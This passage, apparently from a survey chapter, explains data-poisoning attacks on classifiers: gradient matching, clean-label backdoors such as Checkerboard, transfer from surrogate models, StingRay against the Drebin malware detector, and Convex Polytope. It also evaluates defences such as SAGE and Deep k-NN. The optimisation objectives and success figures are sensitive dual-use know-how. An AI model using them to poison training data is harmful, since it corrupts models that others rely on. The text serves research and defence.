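| 5 | 0 | 151 |

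A small hidden shift is no help to this attacker at all, and beyond that point each increase makes the attack cheaper.

The example also shows why retraining the whole network is a partial defence. If the model learns to measure u separately and add it back, it places the poisons at 10, where people see them. The input at 2 has u = 0, so it stays there.

### Gradient matching

When a network is trained from scratch, its features change during training, so an attacker cannot rely on them staying fixed. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) therefore targets the training steps.

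At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and moves them the opposite way. If the attacker could insert the target x_t with the wrong label y_adv, its gradient would push every layer of the network towards the wanted error. Without label control, the attacker can still try to make correctly labelled images push the same way. They take some training images that already belong to the wanted class and look for small changes Δ_i that minimise

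1 − cos( ∇L(x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇L(x_i + Δ_i, y_i) )

where L is the loss and ∇ its gradient with respect to all the parameters. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Only direction counts, since the length of gradients varies enormously over the course of training. No change may exceed a fixed limit per pixel, usually 8 or 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.

For a two-class logistic classifier on fixed features, the gradient of an example labelled B points directly away from its feature vector. Matching gradients therefore means matching features, so feature collision is roughly the special case of gradient matching in which only the last layer is trained. In a deep network trained from scratch, the gradient-matching objective also covers the early layers, which undid the effect of the single poison in the earlier attack.

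Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step that lowers the ordinary loss also lowers the attacker's. The attacker can't guarantee that alignment, because they optimise the poison for one trained model, while the victim's parameters take many other values during training. But in a poisoned network that the researchers tracked, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training. In a clean network it was negative, so ordinary training worked against the error the attacker wanted.

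They compared three objectives on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and every victim model trained from scratch. "Bullseye" is a later form of feature collision that surrounds the target with poisons.

| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |

Each figure comes from only ten targets, with eight victims per target, but the drop in success for the two feature-based objectives on the deeper network is far too large to be chance. With a pixel limit of 8 and 100 targets, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18.

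Gradient matching also takes far less computing than MetaPoison, an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch. MetaPoison simulated several steps of training on many models at once, which took as much computing as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. Gradient matching needs one trained model and computing time on the order of a single pass. This made it feasible to attack the full ImageNet collection in under four hours on one graphics processor. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

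Model owners usually crop, shift and flip images at random during training, which can weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91% when the attacker applied the same kind of random changes while designing the poison.

### What the attacker gives up

Feature collision requires the attacker to have the function f, which is realistic when the model's owner builds on a public network, as many do. Gradient matching requires less knowledge. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting parameters or the order of its training data. Both attacks can work on unknown models, though less reliably.

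The attacker also has to know the exact target picture in advance. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) aimed gradient matching at a species of bird and tested it on pictures of that species that the attacker had not used. The attack succeeded only 39% of the time. They then designed the poison against several examples of the target and matched the length of the gradients as well as their direction. The new objective raised success by about 21 percentage points on average across four models and two datasets.

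The change to each image must stay small enough for the label to remain correct. In the *SAGE* experiments, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials with a pixel limit of 8, 95% with 16 and 100% with 22.

### Measuring whether a label is clean

A pixel limit is a proxy for whether people would still give the image its label, and researchers rarely ask people directly. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that the literature treats "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property of an attack. They propose measuring it by human label disagreement, which compares each poisoned example's label with the one a person would give.

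The formula needs some repair. As printed, it adds 1 whenever the two labels match, so it counts agreements, and its total grows with the number of poisons. Attacks would be easier to compare by the share of poisoned examples whose label differs from the human one. By that measure, Suciu and colleagues' Android apps would score 11%, with antivirus engines in place of people. Clean data should be scored the same way, because people also disagree with some of its labels.

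The measure would be most useful for text. Changing a few pixels seldom alters what a picture shows, but Fendley and colleagues point out that inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attacks on text therefore tend to use synonyms or rewritten sentences, and readers have to judge whether these preserve the label. Disagreement about labels also differs from suspicion, since everyone may label a picture of a frog with a faint aeroplane across it "frog" and still find it odd.

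### Clean-label backdoors

With a backdoor, the attacker can add the trigger to any input later, so they don't need to know the target in advance. The difficulty is getting the model to learn the trigger from correctly labelled images.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) first tried the simplest approach on CIFAR-10, putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its beak and wings, so training does little to make it rely on a small pattern in the corner. If the same pattern appears on a truck labelled "bird", the pattern is the only thing in the image that explains the label.

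The solution was to make the birds harder for the network to recognise. One method used an image generator to move each bird image partway towards another class. The other slightly changed the image's pixels to mislead a separately trained model. People still saw a bird, but the trigger was now easier for the network to learn than the bird's own features.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, give a similar account, in which the trigger has to compete with the image's own features, and they respond by strengthening the trigger. They look for the pattern δ that stands out most from the natural variation between images. For a pattern of strength α, their measure of this is

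(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

where Σ describes how pixels vary together in natural images. The value is large when the pattern changes an image in ways that natural images hardly ever differ. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so under a simple model of this smoothness the best pattern alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel, like a chessboard. The attacker can work this out without any data or surrogate.

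With pixel changes of at most 10, poisoning 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images produced a backdoor that worked 95.7% of the time. Random noise of the same strength worked 0.6% of the time, so the attack depended on the shape of the pattern. The attack needed more poisoned images on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where 520 gave an 84% success rate. Those 520 images were only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class.

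These results complicate the usual view that a backdoor requires much more poisoned data when the labels are correct. Fendley and colleagues cite a text attack that needed to poison 0.145% of the data to succeed 90% of the time with false labels, and about ten times as much with correct labels. Checkerboard poisoned 0.04% of CIFAR-10, which is much closer to the roughly 0.01% that false-label attacks have needed elsewhere. The Checkerboard paper's comparison with earlier clean-label attacks is less informative, because it used 20 poisoned images, far fewer than many of those attacks were designed for. One of them, Narcissus, succeeded 0.5% of the time in that comparison and 91% of the time in the *SAGE* experiments, which used 500 images.

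### What survives of the original claim

An attacker can choose the error without choosing the labels. Feature collision makes premise 3 false, because the poison belongs to one class for people and to another for the model. Gradient matching works without premise 1 as well. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons had the effect of a mislabelled target even though, in the victim's feature representation, they were spread out like clean examples of their own class rather than gathered around the target.

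Controlling the labels still makes the attack much easier, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's features. Without that control, the attacker needs knowledge of the model, more poisons, or the ability to alter the input later. Correct labels also still help against an attacker who wants errors everywhere, under the conditions of Blum and colleagues' theorem.

### Checking features instead of labels

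If the labels are correct, a defender has to look for poison in the features. Deep k-NN, a simple method of this kind, deletes an example if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a feature representation. This should catch feature collision, since the poison sits among examples of another class. But it can fail when the poisons outnumber the genuine examples around them. In the example of the classifier on a line, the check would remove 26 poisons placed at 0 among 100 genuine As, but if there were 151 poisons, it would remove the As instead.

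Geiping and colleagues report that feature-based filters detect gradient-matching poisons little better than guessing, because the poisons don't stand out. The *SAGE* experiments partly contradict this. SAGE takes its features from a network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not tampered with. Dey and Islam's audit of false labels also worked far better with features from an outside source. SAGE also starts from a few verified examples, including confirmed poisons. The standard set-up used 22 of them, with two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisons.

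For each remaining image i, the method computes a weighted average of the verified verdicts g_j, where g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image:

ĝ_i = Σ exp(τ·s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_ij)

Here s_ij is the similarity between the features of images i and j, and τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. The defender deletes the image if ĝ_i is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean examples as poisons, an image goes only if the poisons weigh, on average, at least ten times as much as the clean examples. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16:

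| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with SAGE | Poisons found | Images deleted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 497 | 769 |
| Bullseye | 100% | 0% | 496 | 832 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 480 | 897 |

EPIC, a defence that discards examples with isolated gradients, also cut gradient matching's success rate to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 images, including only about 60 of the poisons.

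The detection figures are more convincing than the success rates. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 poisons and deleted 225 images in all, yet the attack's success fell from 95% to 10% and the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Losing 0.5% of the training data should not lower accuracy by nearly five points, so some other difference in the retraining probably weakened the attack. That difference may also have made SAGE's result look better than it should.

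SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found about half of the poisons and reduced the Bullseye attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Another defence, FLARE, reduced them to between 5% and 10%, but its models correctly classified only about half of ordinary images.

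Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part of using SAGE. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poison has to examine about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who missed image-only poisons as often as Zeng and colleagues' experts did would need to examine about 1,400. Against Checkerboard's 20 poisons, even a perfect inspector would need nearly 5,000. A defender who has already noticed an attack and traced it to its source may need far fewer. SAGE also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though somewhat less effective, and nobody has yet tested SAGE against this.

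Checkerboard's poisons escaped two other detectors on CIFAR-10. PoisonSpot, which tracks how each example influences the model during training, found one of the 20 and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean images. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features, scored the poisoned class 1.3, far below its threshold of about 7.4. *HalluProbe* (2026) suggests that defences that monitor the trained model in use may work better against clean-label backdoors than those that search the training data.

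One simple defence of that kind is to blur each input before it reaches the model, which removes the fine pattern. A fairly strong blur cut the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. Yang, Huang and colleagues then switched to a coarser pattern and 100 poisons, and the success rate recovered to between 51% and 71%.

A more fundamental repair would be to make models rate similarity as people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a step towards this, in which researchers trained a model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust several large image models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data. An attacker who searches for the remaining differences would be a harder test of this repair.

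## What it means for a poisoning attack to transfer, and what makes it do so

An attacker who cannot choose the labels has to exploit the victim model's features, usually without seeing inside it. The attacker therefore depends on transfer, meaning that poison designed on a surrogate model also causes the intended error in the victim.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) measures transfer by the victim's loss on clean validation examples after it has trained on the poison, with a higher loss meaning better transfer. For an error-specific attack, the natural counterpart is the loss on V′, the attacker's list of desired answers, where a lower loss is better. Either measure needs a baseline, because a victim that resists all poison will also resist poison designed on a surrogate. A good baseline is the damage that the same amount of poison does when the attacker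 knows the victim fully.

### Surviving a new training run

Transfer is simpler for evasion attacks, which target models that are already trained. The attacker alters an input to fool one model, and the attack transfers if the input causes the same mistake in another. In poisoning, the victim model hasn't been trained yet when the attacker designs the poison. To transfer, the poison has to affect the victim's training as it affected the surrogate's.

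*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on finished models, using a simple construction that also helps to explain poisoning. It considers two networks that give the same answer to every possible input but represent inputs differently. The second network's features are a linear transformation of the first's, and its final weights compensate for the change. The answers are identical, so any disguised input that fools one network must fool the other. A change made directly to the internal features usually won't carry over. If the second network's features are a randomly rotated copy of the first's, such a change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and with 512 features the average size of its effect is only about 3.5% of that on the first network. In tests on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed,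 changes to the pixels worked almost as well on other networks, while changes to the features mostly failed.

Poison enters a model as an ordinary input, so one might expect it to transfer as well as a disguised input does. But training works through the features. Suppose the first network represents the poison as (1, 1) and the target as (1, −0.5). The second network doubles the second feature and halves the weight on it, so the two networks still give identical answers. Now train the last layer of each network for one small step on the poison. The target's score for the poison's label changes in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors:

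- First network: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5
- Second network: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

Two models can give the same output on every input and still learn different things from the same example, because they differ in which inputs they treat as similar. The same poison can therefore push the target towards the poison's label in one model and away from it in the other.

Even an attacker who knows the victim's data and architecture usually faces a version of the transfer problem, because a neural network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports uneven results from a test that used gradient matching to try to get 100 aeroplane pictures misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, with eight random starts for each attack. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked all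 eight times, but 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

Attackers can prepare for an unknown model by designing the poison on several surrogate models. In *MetaPoison* (2020), poison designed on a single surrogate was ineffective, and the full attack used 24 surrogates at different stages of training. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters while designing the poison raised the attack's success rate from 51% to 60%.

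### What the attacker may get wrong

A surrogate can differ from the victim in several ways:

- **Training data.** The attacker may have to collect similar data from elsewhere. The amount of data matters too. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that success varied with the size of the dataset, although papers usually report poison only as a percentage.
- **Input features.** As in the earlier malware example, poison does nothing if it changes only features that the victim ignores.
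- **Learning algorithm.** This includes the loss, the optimiser and routine steps such as random cropping and flipping, which greatly weakened every attack tested in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*.
- **Architecture.** A different design can learn different features from the same pictures.
- **Random seed.** Two runs of the same program on the same data produce different parameters.

The differences matter less if the owner trains only a new last layer on a public network, because the attacker can download the same network.

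### The example on a line, with an unknown victim

The classifier on a line can show how much a wrong guess about the features weakens the attack. The surrogate again classifies by x − u, where x is the position people see and u is hidden from them. Suppose the victim classifies by x − w·u, and the attacker doesn't know w. The two models agree on all ordinary examples because those have u = 0.

The attacker wants the input at 2 classified as B. As before, the clean data has 100 A examples at 0 and 100 B examples at 10. The table includes three possible poisons: a mislabelled one at x = 0 with u = 0; a clean-label one at x = 10 with u = 10, which people correctly label B; and a clean-label one at x = 5 with u = 5. The surrogate maps both clean-label poisons to 0.

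| Victim's w | Copies needed, mislabelled poison | Copies needed, clean-label poison at 10 | Copies needed, clean-label poison at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| 0.8 | 151 | 301 | 201 |
| 0.6 | 151 | No number is enough | 301 |
| 0.4 | 151 | No number is enough | 601 |
| 0.2 | 151 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

At w = 0.8, the clean-label poison from x = 10 lands at 2 instead of 0 in the victim model, so the attacker needs about twice as many copies. At w = 0.6, it lands at 4. The B average must fall below 4 to flip the input at 2, and no number of copies at 4 can bring it that low.

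The mislabelled poison works equally well for every w because it has no hidden shift whose effect would depend on the victim's features. An attacker who controls labels can therefore be wrong about those features without weakening the attack, while an attacker who doesn't control labels needs a good surrogate. Even with label control, the attacker still needs to know how much clean data the victim has. If the victim had 1,000 clean examples of each class, the mislabelled poison would need 1,501 copies, and an attacker who had planned for 100 would fail.

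The two clean-label poisons do equally well on the surrogate but not equally well on other victims, so the attacker cannot tell from the surrogate which will transfer better. The one at x = 5 relies on a smaller hidden shift, so a wrong guess about w moves it less. But a labeller might call it A, because it lies exactly where people switch from A to B.

### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues derive a more general account from a linear approximation of the loss. With one poisoned example, the loss on the validation examples after training depends on that example's position. Let G be the gradient of this loss with respect to the position for the victim, and Ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. Each gradient points in the direction in which moving the poisoned example would raise that model's loss fastest.

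The attacker knows only Ĝ, so they move the poison a small distance ε in the direction Ĝ/‖Ĝ‖. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

ε (Ĝ · G)/‖Ĝ‖ = ε ‖G‖ cos(Ĝ, G)

An attacker who knew the victim would move the poison along G, making the cosine 1 and raising the loss by ε‖G‖. An error-specific attacker who wants to lower the loss on V′ takes the opposite step, but the cosine and ‖G‖ still determine how well it works on the victim.

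The length ‖G‖ measures how strongly the victim responds to poison. It is a property of the victim, so the choice of surrogate doesn't affect it. Models that fit their data more flexibly tend to have larger gradients. Regularisation, which usually penalises large parameters during training, makes a model smoother and its gradients smaller. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only within one learning algorithm, so a linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to attack.

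The cosine measures alignment, or how far the surrogate and the victim agree on which way to move the poison. At 0.5, the attack has half the effect it would have had with full knowledge. At 0 it has none, and below 0 it backfires. (Gradient matching also uses a cosine, but that one compares the poison's gradient with the target's inside a single model.)

In the example on a line, a victim with w = 0.6 has perfect alignment with the surrogate with respect to u. Its gradient is smaller, so the clean-label poison from x = 10 moves the boundary 60% as far. If w were negative, the alignment would be −1, and the poison would move the boundary the wrong way.

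Transfer also depends on a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which doesn't appear in the formula. Real attacks take many steps and stop when no small step improves the result. If the surrogate's loss has many peaks, the attack may stop at one that exists only for that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure variability by training the surrogate on different samples of data from the same source and computing the variance of the loss at a given attack point. If the loss changes a lot from sample to sample, it will probably be different for the victim too.

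### Tests on digits and faces

To test this account, Demontis and colleagues poisoned classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. Each training set had 500 digits, and the attacker could add up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the resulting set. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers (linear models trained on squared error) and SVMs that can learn curved boundaries. Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The victims also included neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), but these weren't used as surrogates because the attack couldn't be computed efficiently for them.

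When the attacker knew the victim model, weakly regularised models were more vulnerable than strongly regularised ones of the same kind, as the theory predicts. When the attacker didn't know it, the best surrogates were usually those that matched its complexity, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates transferred better to linear classifiers in general. The more closely the surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's, the more the poison resembled what an attacker with full knowledge would have made, and the closer it came to doing as much damage.

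Variability mattered less, and for SVM surrogates, more variability was even associated with better transfer. In the same paper's evasion tests, smooth and strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average, so a surrogate that is good for evasion may be a poor choice for poisoning.

Some transferred attacks did more damage than attacks designed on the victim itself. This is consistent with the formula, even though a cosine cannot exceed 1, because the formula describes only a single small step. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim can still get stuck at a low local maximum of the victim's loss, and designing the poison on a smoother surrogate can avoid this. A white-box result is therefore the best result the optimiser found, and the true worst case may be higher.

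Random forests were quite resistant, and so were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few strange digits without changing their predictions for other digits. Similar tests on photographs of faces, with 300 training images, confirmed the main findings, but showed no significant difference in transfer between attacks from strongly and weakly regularised surrogates.

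Cinà and colleagues cite this study for the claim that surrogate attacks transfer "with high probability" under mild conditions. That claim is too strong for the study's poisoning results, given how well the random forests resisted the attacks. The attacker also cannot measure alignment without access to the victim model, so alignment is more useful for explaining why an attack transferred than for predicting whether one will.

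### Tests on spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues had earlier run what they believed were the first transfer tests for poisoning. Their attacker knew the victim's exact training data and everything else except the learning algorithm. That made the task easier than in most real cases, but it isolated the effect of the algorithm.

One dataset contained 4,601 emails, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other contained 530 ransomware programs and 549 harmless ones, described by 400 features of their behaviour. For each test, the researchers trained on 100 examples and added up to 20 mislabelled poisons. They compared two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline, to a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons.

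| Poison designed on | Effect on the other linear classifier | Effect on the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier | Very similar to its effect on the surrogate | Smaller, but noticeable |

Poison designed on the neural network did much less damage to either linear classifier.

Poor transfer only partly explains the weaker effect on the neural network. On spam, the network was harder to poison even when the attacker knew everything about it, with its error rising to at most 25%, compared with 30% for the linear classifiers. On ransomware, however, it seemed as vulnerable as they were, so its resistance to poisoning explains less of the gap there.

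Poisons did not transfer usefully in a smaller test on the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons designed on a logistic classifier had no effect on a convolutional network, the kind commonly used for images. Poisons designed on the convolutional network hardly raised the logistic classifier's error, having about as much effect as random label flips.

This test provides little evidence about transfer to or from convolutional networks in general. The poisons designed on the convolutional network hardly harmed that network itself, so there was almost no effect to transfer. The comparison with random label flips is more informative. The optimiser changed the digits too slightly to affect the logistic classifier, so only the false labels had an effect. The mislabelled poison in the example on a line works in the same way, since its effect doesn't depend on how the victim model estimates the hidden quantity.

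Both research teams tested the transfer of availability attacks, which aimed to raise the overall error. Their data had two natural classes, except in the small digit test and in the face test, which grouped six people into one person and everyone else. None of the transferred attacks aimed for a particular wrong answer in a problem with many classes. The tests show that poison can work on an unfamiliar learning algorithm, but leave open whether an attacker can choose which errors that algorithm makes.

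### Designing poison for the least favourable victim

If poison fails because the attacker fitted it too closely to one surrogate, the attacker can plan for less favourable victims. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, do this without training many surrogates. They start from a surrogate with parameters θ* and look for a small change v to those parameters that weakens the attack as much as possible. Then they improve the poison against the changed model:

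min over P of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Q(θ* + v)

Here P is the poison, ρ limits the change to the parameters, and Q is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. The method favours poison that keeps working when the parameters change slightly, as they will in a new training run. On the line, the same reasoning would favour the clean-label poison at x = 5 over the one at x = 10.

One of the tests used an availability attack called error-minimising noise. It slightly changes every training image so that the label is easy to predict from the change, and the model learns little about the picture itself. The researchers made the noise on a ResNet-18 and trained other architectures on the altered images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

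| Victim | Accuracy with the original attack | Accuracy with the worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| VGG11 | 35.3% | 20.2% |
| Vision transformer | 40.6% | 36.5% |

The worst-case version was stronger everywhere, but it helped least on the vision transformer, whose design differs most from the surrogate's. This makes sense because the search covers only small changes to one network's parameters, not other architectures.

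Poison for recommender systems has a similar weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) finds that attacks designed on one recommender overfit to it, and calls the assumption that they will work on others "precarious". Its remedy is also to design the poison against the worst-case victim instead of a fixed surrogate.

### Is a modest goal easier to transfer?

Demontis and colleagues say that availability attacks are much harder to transfer than integrity attacks, because integrity attacks have "a much more modest goal" of changing a few predictions. They give this as a reason for studying availability attacks but do not test it.

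The claim is plausible if it is about how much poison an attack needs. Gradient matching can cause a chosen error in a neural network by altering 1% of the training images. Attacks on a network's overall accuracy usually have to alter nearly all of them. In He and colleagues' experiments, one such attack cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 11.9% when it altered every image, but only to 88.2% when it altered 80% of them.

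But an attack that needs little poison doesn't necessarily keep more of its effect on a new victim. On the line, 151 copies of the clean-label poison from x = 10 move the surrogate's boundary from 5 to just under 2, but they move the boundary of a victim with w = 0.6 only to about 3.2. The victim now misclassifies every input between 3.2 and 5. An attacker who wanted as many errors as possible still gets 60% of the shift, while one who wanted only the input at 2 misclassified fails. If the target were at 4, the same poison would work on both models. A narrow goal can therefore transfer better or worse than a broad one, depending on how far the target lies from the boundary.

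Availability attacks have transferred well in several experiments. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) used features from a ResNet-18 to alter training images and reported an average accuracy drop of 68% across four other architectures. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also used a ResNet-18 to make its poison and found that the poison lowered accuracy more than rival methods did on every architecture tested, from small networks to a vision transformer.

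He and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two goals. When the victim was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, gradient matching's success fell by half, from 73.1% to 36.2%. If an unpoisoned transformer would have been about as accurate as the ResNet, error-minimising noise kept roughly three quarters of its effect. This goes against the claim, but the comparison isn't fair, because the noise altered every training image and gradient matching altered 1%. The paper's backdoor results are even less helpful, because one attack's success on VGG11 is 31.9% in one table and 85.8% in another, with the same amount of poison and the same pixel limit.

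Integrity attacks also differ in how well they transfer. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), using a surrogate with a different architecture or optimiser changed a backdoor's success by at most 3.28%. However, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* cites a severe drop in success for attacks that are designed on a surrogate and target a single input.

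## Experiments on targeted attacks against unknown classifiers

How much less effective a targeted attack is against an unknown classifier depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Suciu and colleagues tested the effects of several gaps in the attacker's knowledge, one at a time, in attacks on an image classifier and the Android malware detector Drebin.

### The FAIL model and StingRay

They describe an attacker by four limits, whose initials spell FAIL:

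- Features: which of the victim's input features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method, including a network's design.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has, and whether the victim trains on the same ones.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The first three limits concern knowledge, and a surrogate can partly make up for them. It can't make up for limited leverage, because even an attacker who knows everything may be able to change few features. For example, an attacker targeting the system that predicts software exploits can write Twitter posts but can't edit the public databases it also uses. Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack succeeded against this system only 6% of the time, even with full knowledge. Against the system that predicts data breaches, StingRay succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and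 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

StingRay makes examples with the desired label more like the target, then trains the surrogate on them. It adds more poison until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. The full version also discards any poison that does noticeable harm by itself, but Suciu and colleagues left this step out when they tested attackers with limited knowledge.

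For images, they used 100 targets from CIFAR-10 and at most 64 poisons per target. For Android, they ran 1,717 attacks with at most 425 poisoned apps each, or 0.5% of the training set. In the table, an attack counts as a success on the victim only if it also worked on the surrogate, because otherwise the attacker would not have launched it.

| Limit on the attacker | Images: surrogate | Images: victim | Android: surrogate | Android: victim |
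|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows only some features | 84–87% | 63–71% | 77–79% | 3–12% |
| Wrong algorithm or settings | 75–83% | 65–67% | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| Has only part of the training data | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |
| Has partly or wholly different data | 70–82% | 62–69% | 36–53% | 21–29% |
| Can change only some features | 80–83% | 70–78% | 32% | 32% |

On images, no gap in the attacker's knowledge made much difference. With 100 targets, chance can move a success rate of 70% by about 9 points in either direction, so these results are consistent with no loss. Even the attacker with full knowledge did slightly worse on the victim than on the surrogate, because the training software processed examples in a different order each time.

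On malware, hiding features from the attacker nearly stopped the attack. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Judging by their surrogate models, both would have expected to succeed more than three quarters of the time.

### Why hidden features mattered for malware

Drebin is a linear classifier with 545,333 possible features, each recording whether an app contains some item, such as a permission or a web address. Suppose, for simplicity, that a malicious app has ten suspicious features, each of which adds 1 to its score, and that the detector flags any app that scores above 5. Poisoning can reduce a feature's weight to zero by putting that feature in many harmless apps. An attacker who knows all ten features can neutralise five of them, and the app passes. An attacker who knows only two can lower the score only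 to 8, so the detector still flags the app. But this attacker's surrogate contains only the two known features, so it gives the app a score of zero, and the attack seems to the attacker to have worked.

Pixels are much more redundant. Suciu and colleagues hid features by cropping a frame from the attacker's images, as if the attacker did not know how wide a view a car's camera had. The object is usually in the middle, so the attacker could still see most of what identified it. (A caption gives the hidden shares as 39% and 66%. However, cropping six or three pixels from each side of a 32-by-32 image leaves 39% or 66% of it, so these are probably the shares that the attacker could see. On that reading, the attacker who saw less did slightly worse.)

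The image attack was also easier in two ways unrelated to features. The desired wrong class was always the surrogate's second choice for the target, so the attacker was pushing the model towards an error that was already relatively likely. The victim had also finished training before it received further batches of 32 images, in which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisoned, rather than training from scratch on a large dataset with a little poison in it. In the Drebin experiment, the victim trained from scratch on the poisoned data. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two systems how much of the difference comes from the kind of features.

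In the malware experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, hiding features protected Drebin much better than hiding the algorithm did. Suciu and colleagues consider feature secrecy the most promising defence for linear classifiers. Security companies already combine public features with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation score. This defence works only while the features stay secret, and it suits systems whose hidden features carry information that the visible ones lack. Hiding the architecture of an image classifier seems to offer little protection, because an attacker can often choose a similar public design as a surrogate. In these tests, even a surrogate network with a missing layer worked well enough.

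In the same paper, evasion attacks lost far more of their effectiveness than poisoning did when the attacker lacked full knowledge of the target. An established evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits worked 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 3% to 20% of the time when the attacker had to guess the features, network or training data. The evasion results show that a disguised input can fail on a network very similar to the one it was designed for. The comparison doesn't establish that poisoning transfers better in general, because the poisoning tests used a different dataset and concentrated doses of poison.

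StingRay also got past defences that look for individually harmful examples. One of these, RONI, discards a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. It corrected none of the 97 successful Android attacks on which it finished running. A variant that checks for errors on the target corrected 15%, but it requires the defender to know which input the attacker chose.

### Surrounding the target

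Feature collision places a poison on top of the target in one network's feature representation, but another network may represent the two quite differently. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed surrounding the target with several poisons instead. They called the attack Convex Polytope, after the shape whose corners are the poisons.

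Let φ(x) be a network's features for an image x, and let x_1, …, x_k be the poisons. The target x_t lies inside the shape if its features are a weighted average of theirs:

φ(x_t) = Σ c_j φ(x_j), with every c_j ≥ 0 and Σ c_j = 1

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, a linear last layer that puts all the poisons in the desired class must put the target there too. This is because the region a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, so it contains every weighted average of the points in it. Conversely, if the target's features are not such an average, some linear classifier can separate the target from the poisons.

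The attacker can't check this condition in the victim's network, so they try to satisfy it in m surrogates at once, by minimising

Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − Σ_j c_ij φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²

where φ_i gives the features in surrogate i. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops a surrogate with large features from dominating. The weights c_ij can differ between surrogates, so the target only has to be somewhere inside the shape in each of them. This is less demanding than a collision, and it leaves fewer visible traces of the target in the poisons.

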